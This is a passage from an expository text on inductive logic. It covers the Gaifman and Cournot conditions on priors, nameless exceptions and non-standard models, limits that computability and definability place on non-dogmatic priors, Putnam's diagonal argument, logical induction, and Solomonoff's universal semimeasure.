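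In the alphabet with only a and p, a separating model can contain only one object, since a second one would make "something is not identical to a" true without a named witness. That object either is p or is not, so the only remaining choice is the probability q that a is p. Any q strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions. "Everything is p" then also gets q, and σ gets 0.

These zeros also limit which opinions a reasoner can combine. Someone might be certain of p(a) and give "everything is p" a probability of 1/2. The probability axioms allow this, but the Gaifman condition doesn't, because the other 1/2 would have to go to σ, which must get zero. Hutter and colleagues prove a general test for opinions about finitely many sentences. Each way of making the sentences true or false is a case. The opinions extend to a probability satisfying the Gaifman condition exactly when the cases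 can be given probabilities that match the opinions and are zero for every case without a separating model.

### Learning every law

The previous section gave a test for when belief in a single law tends to 1 as its instances come in. Hutter and colleagues also prove a version for all laws at once:

*Belief tends to 1 for every law that has a separating model if and only if the prior satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the Cournot condition.*

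One direction follows directly from the test. If a law has a separating model, the Cournot condition makes its prior positive, and the Gaifman condition makes the joint probability of its first n instances tend to that prior, which is all the test requires.

For the other direction, suppose the reasoner can learn every law with a separating model. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the law "for every x, ψ and x = x", so if ψ has a separating model, the law does too. The reasoner can then learn the law, so the law, and therefore ψ, must have positive probability. This proves the Cournot condition.

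The Gaifman condition takes more work, because it applies to all laws, including those without a separating model. Let ∀x φ(x) be such a law, and take any separating interpretation. The law is false there, so some closed term t names an exception, and ¬φ(t) is true. Write χ for ¬φ(t) and consider the weaker law ∀x (φ(x) ∨ χ). It is true in the chosen interpretation, so the reasoner can learn it, and the test gives

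μ(∀x (φ(x) ∨ χ)) = lim μ((φ(t₁) ∨ χ) ∧ … ∧ (φ(tₙ) ∨ χ)) as n → ∞.

Since χ doesn't contain x, the left-hand side is the probability of "∀x φ(x) or χ". These two sentences cannot both be true, so this probability equals μ(∀x φ(x)) + μ(χ). Once t is among the first n terms, χ is also incompatible with φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ), so the right-hand side is μ(χ) plus the limit of μ(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)). Subtracting μ(χ) from both sides leaves the Gaifman condition for the original law.

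This argument and the list construction both assume that at least one separating interpretation exists, but Hutter and colleagues don't state this. The assumption fails for an alphabet with no non-logical symbols, which they use elsewhere as an example. "Something is identical to itself" is true in every interpretation, but it can't have a named witness because the alphabet has no closed terms, so no interpretation is separating. Every probability then trivially satisfies the Cournot condition, and none satisfies the Gaifman condition. Adding one constant fixes this, because an interpretation with a single object, named by that constant, is separating.

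The theorem implies that instances can settle every such law only if the reasoner's prior satisfies the Gaifman condition. If the prior gives positive probability to exceptions that have no name, no adjustment elsewhere in the prior can make up for it.

### Mixing simpler priors

The Cournot condition makes infinitely many demands on one probability, one for each sentence with a separating model. Hutter and colleagues show how to meet them separately. A probability μ satisfies the Cournot condition if and only if it is a mixture

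μ(φ) = m₁μ₁(φ) + m₂μ₂(φ) + m₃μ₃(φ) + …

in which the weights mᵢ are positive and sum to 1, and each component μᵢ is a probability that gives χᵢ probability 1. If μ also satisfies the Gaifman condition, so does every component, and conversely.

Such a mixture satisfies the Cournot condition because μ(χᵢ) is at least mᵢ. Going from the Cournot condition to a mixture is harder. The published proof pairs each χᵢ that isn't certain with its negation, which works only if the negation also has a separating model. In the alphabet with a and p, "everything is identical to a" has a separating model, but its negation doesn't.

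Pairing the sentences is unnecessary. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be positive numbers that sum to 1. For each i, we can subtract (rᵢ/2) × μ(φ ∧ χᵢ) from μ(φ). This amount is a constant multiple of the conditional probability μ(φ | χᵢ), which can serve as the i-th component because it gives χᵢ probability 1. These amounts sum to at most half of μ(φ), so the remainder is never negative. It can go to the component for a valid sentence, because every probability gives a valid sentence 1.

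The equivalence for the Gaifman condition follows from the earlier result about weights. The non-separating interpretations have total weight 0 under the mixture exactly when they have total weight 0 under each component, since every mᵢ is positive.

In the list construction, each component puts all its weight on a single interpretation. Hutter and colleagues also describe a way to build components without choosing whole interpretations, by splitting the possibilities into cases one sentence at a time, as in the first section. When a case includes the sentence "some object is not φ", they immediately choose a term t and give all of that case's weight to ¬φ(t). For example, if "some raven is not black" gets 0.3, they might choose raven 7 and give the whole 0.3 to "raven 7 is not black".

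This guarantees a named witness, and so the Gaifman condition, but it breaks the Cournot condition. For example, "Some raven is not black, but raven 7 is" has a separating model but gets probability zero. Mixing repairs this, because another component of the mixture starts by giving this sentence probability 1, so its witness must then be a different raven. Hutter and colleagues could not characterise all Gaifman probabilities by the weights of such cases, and they call doing so a major open problem.

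### Adding names

Whether a sentence has a separating model depends on the alphabet. If we add a constant b to the alphabet with a and p, σ gets a separating model. Its domain contains two objects, where a names the one that is p and b names the one that is not.

However, the new alphabet has its own problem sentence, "a is p, b is p, and something is not p". A third constant gives this sentence a separating model but creates another problem sentence, and the same happens for any finite number of constants. With n constants and no function symbols, the Gaifman condition makes the reasoner certain that at most n objects exist.

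The conflict disappears if the alphabet has infinitely many constants, because a sentence can mention only finitely many of them. Hutter and colleagues prove that any satisfiable set of sentences has a separating model in some larger alphabet. For a single first-order sentence φ, the spare constants can do the work of the larger alphabet. The derivation uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every satisfiable sentence of first-order logic has a model whose domain is finite or countably infinite:

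1. Take such a model of a satisfiable sentence φ.
2. Since φ is finite, infinitely many constants do not occur in it.
3. Reassign those constants so that every object in the domain gets at least one name. If the domain is finite, some objects get many names.
4. The sentence φ is still true, because none of the reassigned constants occurs in it. Every object now has a name, so the model is separating.

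Every satisfiable sentence in such an alphabet therefore has a separating model, so the Cournot condition and strong non-dogmatism coincide. The list construction then gives a prior that is strongly non-dogmatic and satisfies the Gaifman condition. In higher-order logic, the argument also needs spare constants for properties and functions.

The raven language has infinitely many constants, so it is one of these favourable cases. Pure inductive logic, the mathematical continuation of Carnap's programme, normally uses the same kind of alphabet. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) assumes finitely many one-place predicates and a countable list of constants that "should be thought of as exhausting the universe". By the derivation above, this assumption doesn't force any satisfiable sentence to have probability zero.

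The Gaifman condition gives joint probability zero to some infinite combinations of sentences that have a model. One example is "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, together with "some raven is not black". These sentences are all true in a model with an unnamed non-black raven, but they have no separating model. Strong non-dogmatism allows this zero probability, because no single sentence in the raven language expresses the whole combination.

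Having infinitely many names is also not enough if the names are not spare. Take an alphabet with the constant 0, a successor function S and a predicate B, and consider the sentence

B(0) ∧ ∀x (B(x) → B(S(x))) ∧ ∃x ¬B(x).

The first two parts of the sentence imply B(0), B(S(0)), B(S(S(0))) and so on. These cover every closed term, so the exception to B has no name in any model of the sentence. The sentence is still satisfiable, because the domain may contain objects that can't be reached from 0 by applying S repeatedly. The Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability zero, which makes the reasoner certain of mathematical induction for B. The same argument works for every property that the language can express.

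Suppose a reasoner adopts a Gaifman prior on the alphabet with a and p, then adds b while keeping the old probabilities. The sentence σ still has probability zero, but it now has a separating model, so the extended prior violates the Cournot condition. To avoid this, the reasoner must either choose the names before the prior or replace the prior when adding names.

### Non-standard numbers

Hutter and colleagues illustrate nameless objects in arithmetic with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … and a separate chain of "non-standard" numbers with no beginning or end. The successor function moves each number one step along its own chain. Starting from 0, it never reaches the second chain, so none of that chain's members has a name. Let B hold of everything except one non-standard number. Then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true, but "every number is B" is false.

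This structure has many of the usual properties of the natural numbers. Zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. Even induction holds for every property the language can express. It doesn't fail for B, because the non-standard number just before the exception has property B and doesn't pass it on to the exception.

Hutter and colleagues note that the example depends on having no addition or multiplication. With those operations, the non-standard numbers need a more complicated structure, but they still exist in some models of Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers.

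Mercier and colleagues prove that a reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic, admits all of its models and satisfies the Gaifman condition must give every purely arithmetical sentence probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary natural numbers and 0 if it is false. The proof is by induction on quantifier complexity. The axioms settle any arithmetical sentence whose quantifiers have explicit upper bounds. If every instance of a general sentence has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, then by the Gaifman condition the general sentence does too.

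One example is the sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms". Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, this sentence cannot be proved from them, so its negation is true in some model of the axioms. In any such model, the number that supposedly encodes the proof is non-standard. But for each ordinary number n, the axioms imply that n encodes no such proof. Each of these instances therefore has probability 1, and under the Gaifman condition the general sentence does too.

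The negation is satisfiable together with the axioms but gets probability zero, so this reasoner is technically dogmatic. But most people who talk about "the natural numbers" mean only the ordinary ones, and for them the zero just makes that meaning explicit. Nothing similar restricts "all ravens" to the ravens with numbers.

### Names made from descriptions

Besides using constants and functions, many formal languages can form names with a description operator, usually written ι. It turns a property into a name for the one object that has it, as in "the number that is not B".

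Hutter and colleagues leave this operator out of their logic because it would interfere with learning. In their example with two chains, "the number that is not B" names the non-standard exception. We can then name the numbers after it by counting forward, and those before it with descriptions such as "the number whose successor is not B". Every number then has a name, so the interpretation becomes separating for statements about numbers.

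The Gaifman condition therefore no longer excludes it. The condition now requires the probability of a law to match the limit for *all* its instances, including those that use descriptions, and not just B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. One instance that uses a description is "the number that is not B is B", which is false whenever there is exactly one exception. Observing the ordinary numbers in order never tests that instance.

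The same thing happens to the reasoner from the previous section whose belief in the law stops at 0.8 because a nameless exception might exist. With a description operator, "the raven that is not black" names the exception. The prior then satisfies the Gaifman condition, but belief in the law still stops at 0.8. Without the operator, the Gaifman condition would rule out this prior.

The operator doesn't let the language express anything new, because quantifiers can replace each description. For example, "the number that is not B is even" becomes "exactly one number is not B, and it is even", with some convention for when there is no such number or more than one. Two languages that can express the same things may therefore differ in which priors satisfy the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues say they don't know how to avoid the problem while keeping the operator, for instance by adding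 axioms for it. If the condition is meant to describe learning from observation, its list of terms should name only objects that the reasoner can examine.

### The worlds of Gaifman and Snir

Hutter and colleagues credit Gaifman and Snir with the term "non-dogmatic" when they introduce strong non-dogmatism. But Gaifman and Snir call a sentence consistent only if it is true in at least one of their worlds, where the domain is always the natural numbers and every number has a numeral. These worlds are all separating, so Gaifman and Snir's non-dogmatism requires positive probability only for sentences that can be true when everything has a name. This makes it closer to the Cournot condition. Hutter and colleagues also call the priors they construct to satisfy the Cournot and Gaifman conditions "non-dogmatic", which fits the original usage better.

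The two requirements still differ. The earlier example "1 + 1 = 3" has a separating model, with one object that every numeral names, so the Cournot condition requires it to have positive probability. But it is false in all of Gaifman and Snir's worlds. Every sentence that is true in at least one of those worlds has a separating model, so non-dogmatism cannot conflict with the Gaifman condition there. Gaifman and Snir can therefore include that condition in their definition of a probability without weakening non-dogmatism.

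For domains too large to list, such as the real numbers, Gaifman and Snir suggest adding a name for every object. But this makes the alphabet uncountable, and then even the Cournot condition can be impossible to satisfy. For each real number r, the sentence "r is B and nothing else is" has a separating model. No two of these sentences can both be true, so, as with regularity, only countably many can have positive probability. Naming every object therefore avoids the conflict only when the domain is countable.

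### Is the Cournot condition still dogmatic?

By the definition used here, a prior that satisfies only the Cournot condition can be dogmatic, because it may give zero to the satisfiable sentence σ. The zeros that the condition still allows can prevent a reasoner from learning something true.

Suppose a trustworthy source reports that exactly one raven is not black, and that this raven in fact has no number. A reasoner with a Gaifman prior is certain that the exception has a number. Suppose it gives probability 1/(k(k+1)) to the exception being raven k. After the first n ravens turn out black, the probability that the exception is among the next n is n/(2n+1), which is almost exactly 1/2 for large n. So after a million black ravens, the reasoner still gives probability about 1/2 to finding the exception among the next million, and after a billion, it gives about the same probability to finding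 it among the next billion.

A second reasoner starts with a probability of 0.1 that the exception has no number and spreads the other 0.9 over the numbered ravens in the same proportions. After ten black ravens, the probability that the exception has no number is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/11) = 0.55. After a thousand, it is 0.99. Unlike the first reasoner, this one can learn that the exception is not among the numbered ravens.

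The defence of the Cournot condition is that a reasoner needs these zeros to learn laws from named instances. The theorem about learning every law supports this, since belief can tend to 1 for all laws with separating models only if nameless exceptions have total weight zero. But a reasoner can keep a small probability for nameless exceptions and still become nearly certain of a law. In the previous section's example, reducing the weight of the nameless exception from 0.1 to 0.001 and giving the difference to the fair coin raises the limit of belief in the law from 0.8 to about 0.9975.

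This compromise works only if the probability of the nameless exception is small compared with the law's prior. If the nameless exception has probability 0.001 and the law has a prior of one in a million, belief in the law never rises above about 0.001. A reasoner who wants to learn many improbable laws would have to divide the weight on nameless exceptions carefully.

Mercier and colleagues defend domains in which everything has a name. They argue that even if there are uncountably many objects, the ones we observe form a countable sequence, and inductive logic may only need to help us reason about those. They add that an empiricist may want all uncertainty to disappear once every observation in the sequence has been made, and that statisticians already use such sequences to define the long-run behaviour of their methods.

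This is a good defence when the law concerns observations. Hutter and colleagues describe an artificial agent whose n-th observation is what it sees n seconds after someone switches it on. Its law is that whenever it observes a raven, the raven is black. This law ranges over seconds, each of which has a number, so a nameless exception would have to occur at a time that isn't any number of seconds after the start. The agent loses nothing by ruling that out. But a white raven that the agent never sees doesn't refute the law, so the agent can learn the law without learning that all ravens are black.

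For the law about all ravens, the assumption that every raven has a number is a substantial claim that the reasoner can't learn from evidence. By compactness, any set of sentences in the raven language that allows infinitely many ravens also has a model containing a raven without a number. So no list of axioms or observations can express that every raven has a number. The reasoner has to build the assumption into the prior or into the choice of admissible interpretations, where conditioning can't reverse it.

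## What a computable or definable probability must rule out

If no algorithm decides which sentences of a language are valid, every computable probability on that language gives zero to some satisfiable sentence. The proofs that strongly non-dogmatic priors exist start from a list of the satisfiable sentences, which no computer can produce. Avoiding the list wouldn't make such a prior computable.

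A probability μ is computable if some program, given any sentence φ and any number n, outputs a fraction within 1/n of μ(φ). Suppose a computable μ were strongly non-dogmatic. One could then find out whether φ is satisfiable by running two searches side by side:

1. Compute μ(φ) to within 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and stop if a result exceeds its own margin of error. This search succeeds exactly when μ(φ) > 0, which for a strongly non-dogmatic μ means exactly when φ is satisfiable.
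2. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of ¬φ. By Gödel's completeness theorem, this search succeeds exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

One of the searches must succeed, so the procedure always gives an answer. But Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides satisfiability for first-order logic, and a single two-place predicate is enough to make the problem undecidable.

For any given computable μ, one can even write down a sentence that has a model but gets probability 0. For every program M, there is a sentence ν that has a model exactly when M runs forever. Let M be a program that computes ever better approximations to the probability of its own sentence ν, and halts if they ever show that μ(ν) > 0. (A standard technique lets programs refer to their own code.) If M halted, ν would have no model but positive probability, which the axioms forbid. So M runs forever,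 which means that ν has a model and μ(ν) = 0.

This result does not apply to the plain raven language, because its only predicate takes one argument. Every satisfiable sentence in it has a finite model, and a program can find such models and check sentences in them. The list construction then gives a computable, strongly non-dogmatic prior. No such prior exists once the language also has a predicate for "raven x is heavier than raven y".

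Computable priors still exist for the richer language if one accepts zeros. For example, one can put all the weight on an interpretation with a single object, where checking any sentence takes finitely many steps. But even with zeros, no computable prior can give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If a computable μ did, a program could compute each probability to within 1/4 and output "yes" if the result was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every sentence that the axioms refute. A strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

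### Levels of definability

A formula of arithmetic can define some probabilities that no program computes. The arithmetic hierarchy measures how complicated such a formula has to be. The lowest level contains statements that a computer can check directly, such as "some number below 100 divides n". Putting "for every x" in front of such a statement gives a Π₁ statement, and putting "for every x there is a y" in front gives a Π₂ statement. The corresponding statements that begin with "there is" are Σ₁, Σ₂ and so on.

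A set or function is at level n of the hierarchy if both a Σₙ formula and a Πₙ formula define it. Level 1 contains exactly what a computer can compute. Level 2 contains what it could compute if it could look up which programs halt. Equivalently, level 2 contains what a computer can compute by guessing, if for each input it changes its guess only finitely many times and ends with the correct one.

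Gaifman and Snir set a probability's level by its values on quantifier-free sentences about the empirical symbols. The fair coin and Laplace's prior are at level 1. If a probability is at level n, its values on Πₘ sentences can be at a higher level, but no higher than m + n. So a prior that is computable on quantifier-free sentences may have values on sentences with quantifiers that no program computes.

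No single formula of arithmetic defines all the values of such a probability. In Gaifman and Snir's worlds, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, so a formula that defined all the values would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, because we could use it to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

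Mercier and colleagues object that Gaifman and Snir's measure of complexity leaves out the arithmetical sentences that were the reason for enriching the language. They instead require probability 1 only for what the Peano axioms prove, and admit non-standard models. The whole probability function can then be definable at a fairly low level. It still can't be computable, for the reason given above about theorems and refutable sentences.

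### A sentence that every definable prior rules out

Gaifman and Snir prove that a single consistent sentence gets probability zero from every definable probability, whatever its level. To construct it, give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, and let τ be the sentence "a raven is black exactly when its number is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic". The language has no word for "true", so τ uses a list of conditions:

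- The raven for a simple equation, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is black exactly when the equation is correct.
- The ravens for a sentence and its negation have opposite colours.
- The raven for a conjunction is black exactly when the ravens for both parts are.
- The raven for "for every x, ψ(x)" is black exactly when the ravens for ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on all are.
- A raven whose number is not the code of a sentence is not black.

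Exactly one way of colouring the ravens meets these conditions, so τ is consistent. Suppose a definable probability P gives τ a positive value. Let ψ be a sentence of arithmetic with code c. If ψ is true, then τ implies B(c), so P(τ ∧ B(c)) = P(τ) > 0. If ψ is false, then τ implies ¬B(c), so P(τ ∧ B(c)) = 0. Thus P(τ ∧ B(c)) is positive exactly when ψ is true. Since P is definable, this would make truth in arithmetic definable, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

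The list construction for Gaifman and Snir's worlds gives τ a positive probability, so the resulting prior can't be definable. Undefinability is a stronger limitation than uncomputability, since no formula of arithmetic specifies the prior's values even on sentences like B(1) ∧ ¬B(2).

The sentence τ is Π₂, but a Π₁ sentence is enough if the language has an empirical function symbol F. F(c) = 0 then means that the sentence with code c is true. When a universal sentence with code c is false, F(c) − 1 is a counterexample, so the Π₁ sentence doesn't need an existential quantifier.

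### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hardly anyone would consider the sentence τ as a hypothesis about ravens, but computable priors also give zero to much simpler laws. In a 1963 critique of Carnap's inductive logic, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to find such laws. According to the reconstruction in Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Putnam asked for a computable method that eventually detects every computable pattern, and proved that no such method exists.

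The proof constructs a pattern from the reasoner's own forecasts. Go through the ravens in order. If the forecast that the next raven is black is 1/2 or less, make it black. Otherwise, make it not black. The colour chosen never had a forecast above 1/2. For Laplace's prior, the first steps are:

| Raven | Forecast for "black" | Colour chosen | Forecast for that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
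| 2 | 2/3 | not black | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | not black | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | not black | 3/7 |

Even if the ravens' colours alternate forever, a reasoner with Laplace's prior never learns the law "exactly the odd-numbered ravens are black", which is one of the simplest patterns. The reasoner gives the first six instances a joint probability of 1/140, and this probability tends to 0 as the pattern continues.

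The half-law, half-coin prior's first forecast is 3/4, so the procedure makes raven 1 not black. It then makes every later raven black. The result is "all ravens except raven 1 are black", the earlier example of a law that this prior can't learn.

If we add the missing law to the prior, the procedure produces another missing law. Suppose we give half the weight to the alternating law and half to Laplace's prior. The forecast for raven 1 is now 3/4, so the procedure makes raven 1 not black, which refutes the alternating law. From then on, the forecasts are Laplace's, and the procedure makes raven 2 black, raven 3 black, raven 4 not black, raven 5 black and so on. The new law is the alternating one with the colours of the first two ravens swapped.

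In these examples, the forecasts are fractions that a program can calculate exactly. It may only be able to approximate other forecasts, and then it can't always tell whether a forecast is exactly 1/2 or slightly above. Gaifman and Snir therefore allow a small margin 1/k. They compute each forecast for "black" to within 1/(2k) and make the raven black if the result is at most 1/2 + 1/(2k). In that case, the true forecast for "black" is at most 1/2 + 1/k. Otherwise, that forecast is above 1/2, so the forecast for "not black" is below 1/2.

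For every computable prior and every k, there is thus a computable set C such that each instance of the law "a raven is black exactly when its number is in C" has probability at most 1/2 + 1/k given all the earlier instances. With k = 10, the first hundred instances have a joint probability of at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. This bound approaches zero as the number of instances grows, so the law has probability zero. If the instances up to some point have joint probability zero, so does the law. The same construction works for definable priors at higher levels, with C at the same level as the prior.

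### Ruling out less at a higher level

Another computable prior can give probability 1 to the law that Putnam's argument constructs. Gaifman and Snir prove that, at every level n of the hierarchy, each prior P gives probability 0 to some law that another prior Q at the same level gives probability 1. The mixture ½P + ½Q is also at level n and is strictly less dogmatic than P. No computable prior is therefore the least dogmatic, since level 1 always contains a less dogmatic one.

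A computable prior can cover infinitely many patterns if a single program can list them. For example, a program can list all the patterns that eventually repeat, such as "black, black, not black" over and over after some irregular start. Giving the m-th pattern on the list a weight of 1/2ᵐ produces a computable prior that can learn any of them. Putnam's construction then gives a computable pattern that this prior misses, which must be one that never settles into repetition. No program can list all the computable patterns, because weighting that list in the same way would produce a computable prior that misses none of them, and Putnam's argument shows that no such prior exists.

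A prior at level n + 1 can cover everything that priors at level n cover. Gaifman and Snir list all the level-n priors and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Some of the candidate formulas don't define a probability, so the construction follows each candidate until it breaks a rule or gives no answer, and from then on replaces its values with harmless ones. Detecting a missing answer requires information not available at level n, so the mixture is one level higher. For n = 1, the result is essentially the mixture of all computable probabilities that Solomonoff considered in 1964. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff already knew this mixture was not computable.

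If the empirical symbols are all predicates, some level-2 prior also gives positive probability to every consistent Π₁ sentence, which no mixture of computable priors does. This prior is a mixture with a separate component for each such sentence. In the component for the law "no two neighbouring ravens are both black", for example, raven 1 can be black or not, so each option gets probability 1/2. If raven 1 is black, raven 2 can't be, so "raven 2 is not black" gets probability 1. Otherwise, each option for raven 2 again gets 1/2, and so on. The law has probability 1 in its own component, so it has positive probability in the mixture.

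In this example, we can easily see which colours the law still allows. In general, by compactness, a law is consistent with the colours chosen so far exactly when every finite set of its instances is consistent with them. A computer would have to check infinitely many finite sets, but someone who knew which programs halt could tell whether they all are. This puts the prior at level 2. Putnam's argument shows that no prior at level 1 would work, because the laws it constructs for computable priors are Π₁.

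Here is how the levels compare, for languages whose empirical symbols are predicates:

| Level of the prior | What it can give positive probability | What must get zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (computable) | All patterns on one computable list | Some computable pattern, and τ |
| 2 | Every consistent Π₁ sentence, and whatever any level-1 prior makes positive | Some level-2 pattern, and τ |
| n + 1 | Whatever any level-n prior makes positive | Some level-(n + 1) pattern, and τ |
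| Not definable | Every consistent sentence | Nothing that is consistent |

Gaifman and Snir suspected that the same trade-off appears within level 1, between faster and slower programs. They left open whether a primitive recursive prior (roughly, one computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance) can give positive probability to every primitive recursive law.

### Beliefs that converge

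A computer can still approach a level-2 prior by revising its estimates forever. This is consistent with the proof at the start of this section, because the proof depends on knowing each estimate's margin of error. Once an estimate exceeds its margin, μ(φ) must be positive. If the estimates converge at an unknown speed, no estimate guarantees that μ(φ) is positive. For example, if the estimate for a sentence has been 0.3 for a billion days, the limit may be 0.3, or the computer may find a contradiction tomorrow and lower the estimate to 0.

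The computer scientist Abram Demski proposed a prior of this kind in 2012. A random process draws sentences from a distribution that gives every sentence a positive chance, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually kept. Any satisfiable φ might be drawn first, so the prior is strongly non-dogmatic. A computer can't check consistency, but on day n it can reject the contradictions it finds within n steps, and its estimates converge to the right values.

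Later work changed the sampling. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version that draws programs with possibly infinite output instead of single sentences, and gives a computable approximation to it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that requires the sentences to be consistent only in propositional logic, which a computer can check with truth tables. The reasoner then updates on proofs as evidence, and its beliefs converge to a proper probability on sentences. "Untrollable" means that nobody can keep pushing these beliefs up and down by choosing which proofs to reveal.

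### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed theory of this type. In it, a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences every day while a theorem prover slowly lists the consequences of some theory Γ. The paper treats the probability of φ on day n as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices, using at most polynomial time each day. It exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where the possible gains and losses are those under truth values that the theorems listed so far still allow.

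A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one. They also prove that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limits form a probability that gives 1 to every sentence Γ proves.

This limiting probability is non-dogmatic: it gives a positive value to every sentence that Γ does not refute, and a value below 1 to every sentence that Γ does not prove. If Γ contains only logical truths, this is strong non-dogmatism. To see why, suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence φ tended to 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After 20 purchases, the trader would have spent less than $1 and would own shares worth $20 if φ is true. Since Γ never refutes φ, this gain always remains possible, and it grows without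 limit as the trader keeps buying. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, which is impossible for a logical inductor.

The daily prices don't have this property. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes each day's prices as a finite list, with every sentence not on the list priced at 0. Even if all the prices on day 23 were set to 0, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is one. These zeros do no lasting harm because the reasoner recalculates its prices every day, without having to condition on new information from the previous day's prices.

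Non-dogmatism about single sentences doesn't guarantee positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms. If each axiom had probability 1/2 independently of the others, all of them together would have probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which they call uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list the axioms of a theory, and they are consistent with Γ, then the limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number for all n. A logical inductor that starts with pure logic therefore gives positive limiting probability to all the axioms of standard set theory together, if set theory is consistent.

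"Logical Induction" also gives a lower bound for each sentence. If the shortest program that prints φ is κ bits long, and Γ does not refute φ, then the limiting probability of φ is at least C × 2^(−κ), where the constant C doesn't depend on φ. To print the millionth sentence on a computable list, a program needs only the code for generating the list and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 binary digits plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The bound for that sentence is roughly a constant times 2⁻³⁰, whereas weights that halve at every step guarantee only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theory gives no useful bound on how long the probabilities take to get near their limits, and the paper describes the algorithm as impractical.

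Let Γ be Peano arithmetic in a language that also has the predicate B. A logical inductor's limiting probability is definable, because it is at level 2, and it gives τ a positive value, because τ is consistent with Γ. This doesn't contradict Gaifman and Snir's theorem about τ, because the inductor also gives weight to non-standard models of arithmetic. In such a model, the black ravens mark the sentences that are true in that model, which can include sentences that are false of the ordinary numbers. So we can't tell from a positive P(τ ∧ B(c)) whether the sentence with code c is true.

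### The zeros of Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's universal prior, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, is another attempt to get around Putnam's argument. No program can list all the computable probabilities and nothing else, because some candidate programs stop giving answers. Levin therefore allowed incomplete answers. A *semimeasure* is like a probability on sequences of 0s and 1s, except that the probabilities of the two possible next digits may add up to less than 1. A program can list all the semimeasures that computers can approximate from below, using estimates that never decrease. The universal semimeasure is a mixture of all of these and can itself be approximated from below.

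Forecasts derived from the prior are more complicated, because a forecast is a ratio, and the estimate of a ratio can go down when its denominator goes up. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) credits Sterkenburg with the observation that, by Putnam's argument, these forecasts are computable only in the limit. It adds that two standard defences of the prior are in tension. The first is that the choice of programming language doesn't matter because the resulting priors converge. The second is that people can use an uncomputable prior by approximating it. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, so the convergence need not carry over to the approximations that people would use.

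The universal semimeasure gives positive probability to every computable sequence, but zero to some sets of uncomputable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues' main example is the set of completions of Peano arithmetic. A completion is a consistent theory that extends the axioms and decides every sentence. One can write it as a sequence whose n-th digit is 1 if the theory contains the n-th sentence and 0 if it contains that sentence's negation.

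Suppose these sequences together had probability 0.10. The beginnings of completions, if long enough, then have a total probability only slightly above 0.10, say at most 0.12. A program could store the finite set of beginnings of one such length. To answer a question about the n-th sentence, it would raise its estimates until sequences with these beginnings had a total probability of at least 0.09, then give the answer with most of that probability.

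If the program answered "no" to a theorem, at least 0.045 of the weight would be on sequences that reject the theorem and so aren't completions. That would leave at most 0.12 − 0.045 = 0.075 for the completions, but they have 0.10. Answering "yes" to a refutable sentence would lead to the same contradiction. So the program would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues give this argument for a similar set of sequences, defined by which programs output 0 and which output 1.

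Conditioning the universal semimeasure on one Peano axiom after another therefore can't give sensible beliefs about arithmetic. The probability of the axioms seen so far tends to zero, and the conditional probabilities may become unreliable. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it is uniformly non-dogmatic. Its limiting probability for any finite sequence is at least a fixed positive multiple of the universal semimeasure's, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

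### Universal truths of arithmetic

If computable beliefs converge to 1 on every true Π₁ sentence of arithmetic and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they must converge to arbitrarily low values on some true Π₂ sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley announced this theorem, by Will Sawin and Demski, in *New report* (2014).

A simple version of the argument assumes that the limits form a probability on sentences. Take a false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". Some number a is a counterexample, so the Π₁ sentence "for every y, not R(a, y)" is true. Its limit is 1, so the limit of the false Π₂ sentence is 0. Suppose that every true Π₂ sentence had a limit above some fixed ε > 0. A computer could then guess "true" whenever the current probability was above ε/2 and "false" otherwise. For each Π₂ sentence, it would change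 its guess only finitely often and end up right. That would put the truth of Π₂ sentences at level 2, which computability theory rules out.

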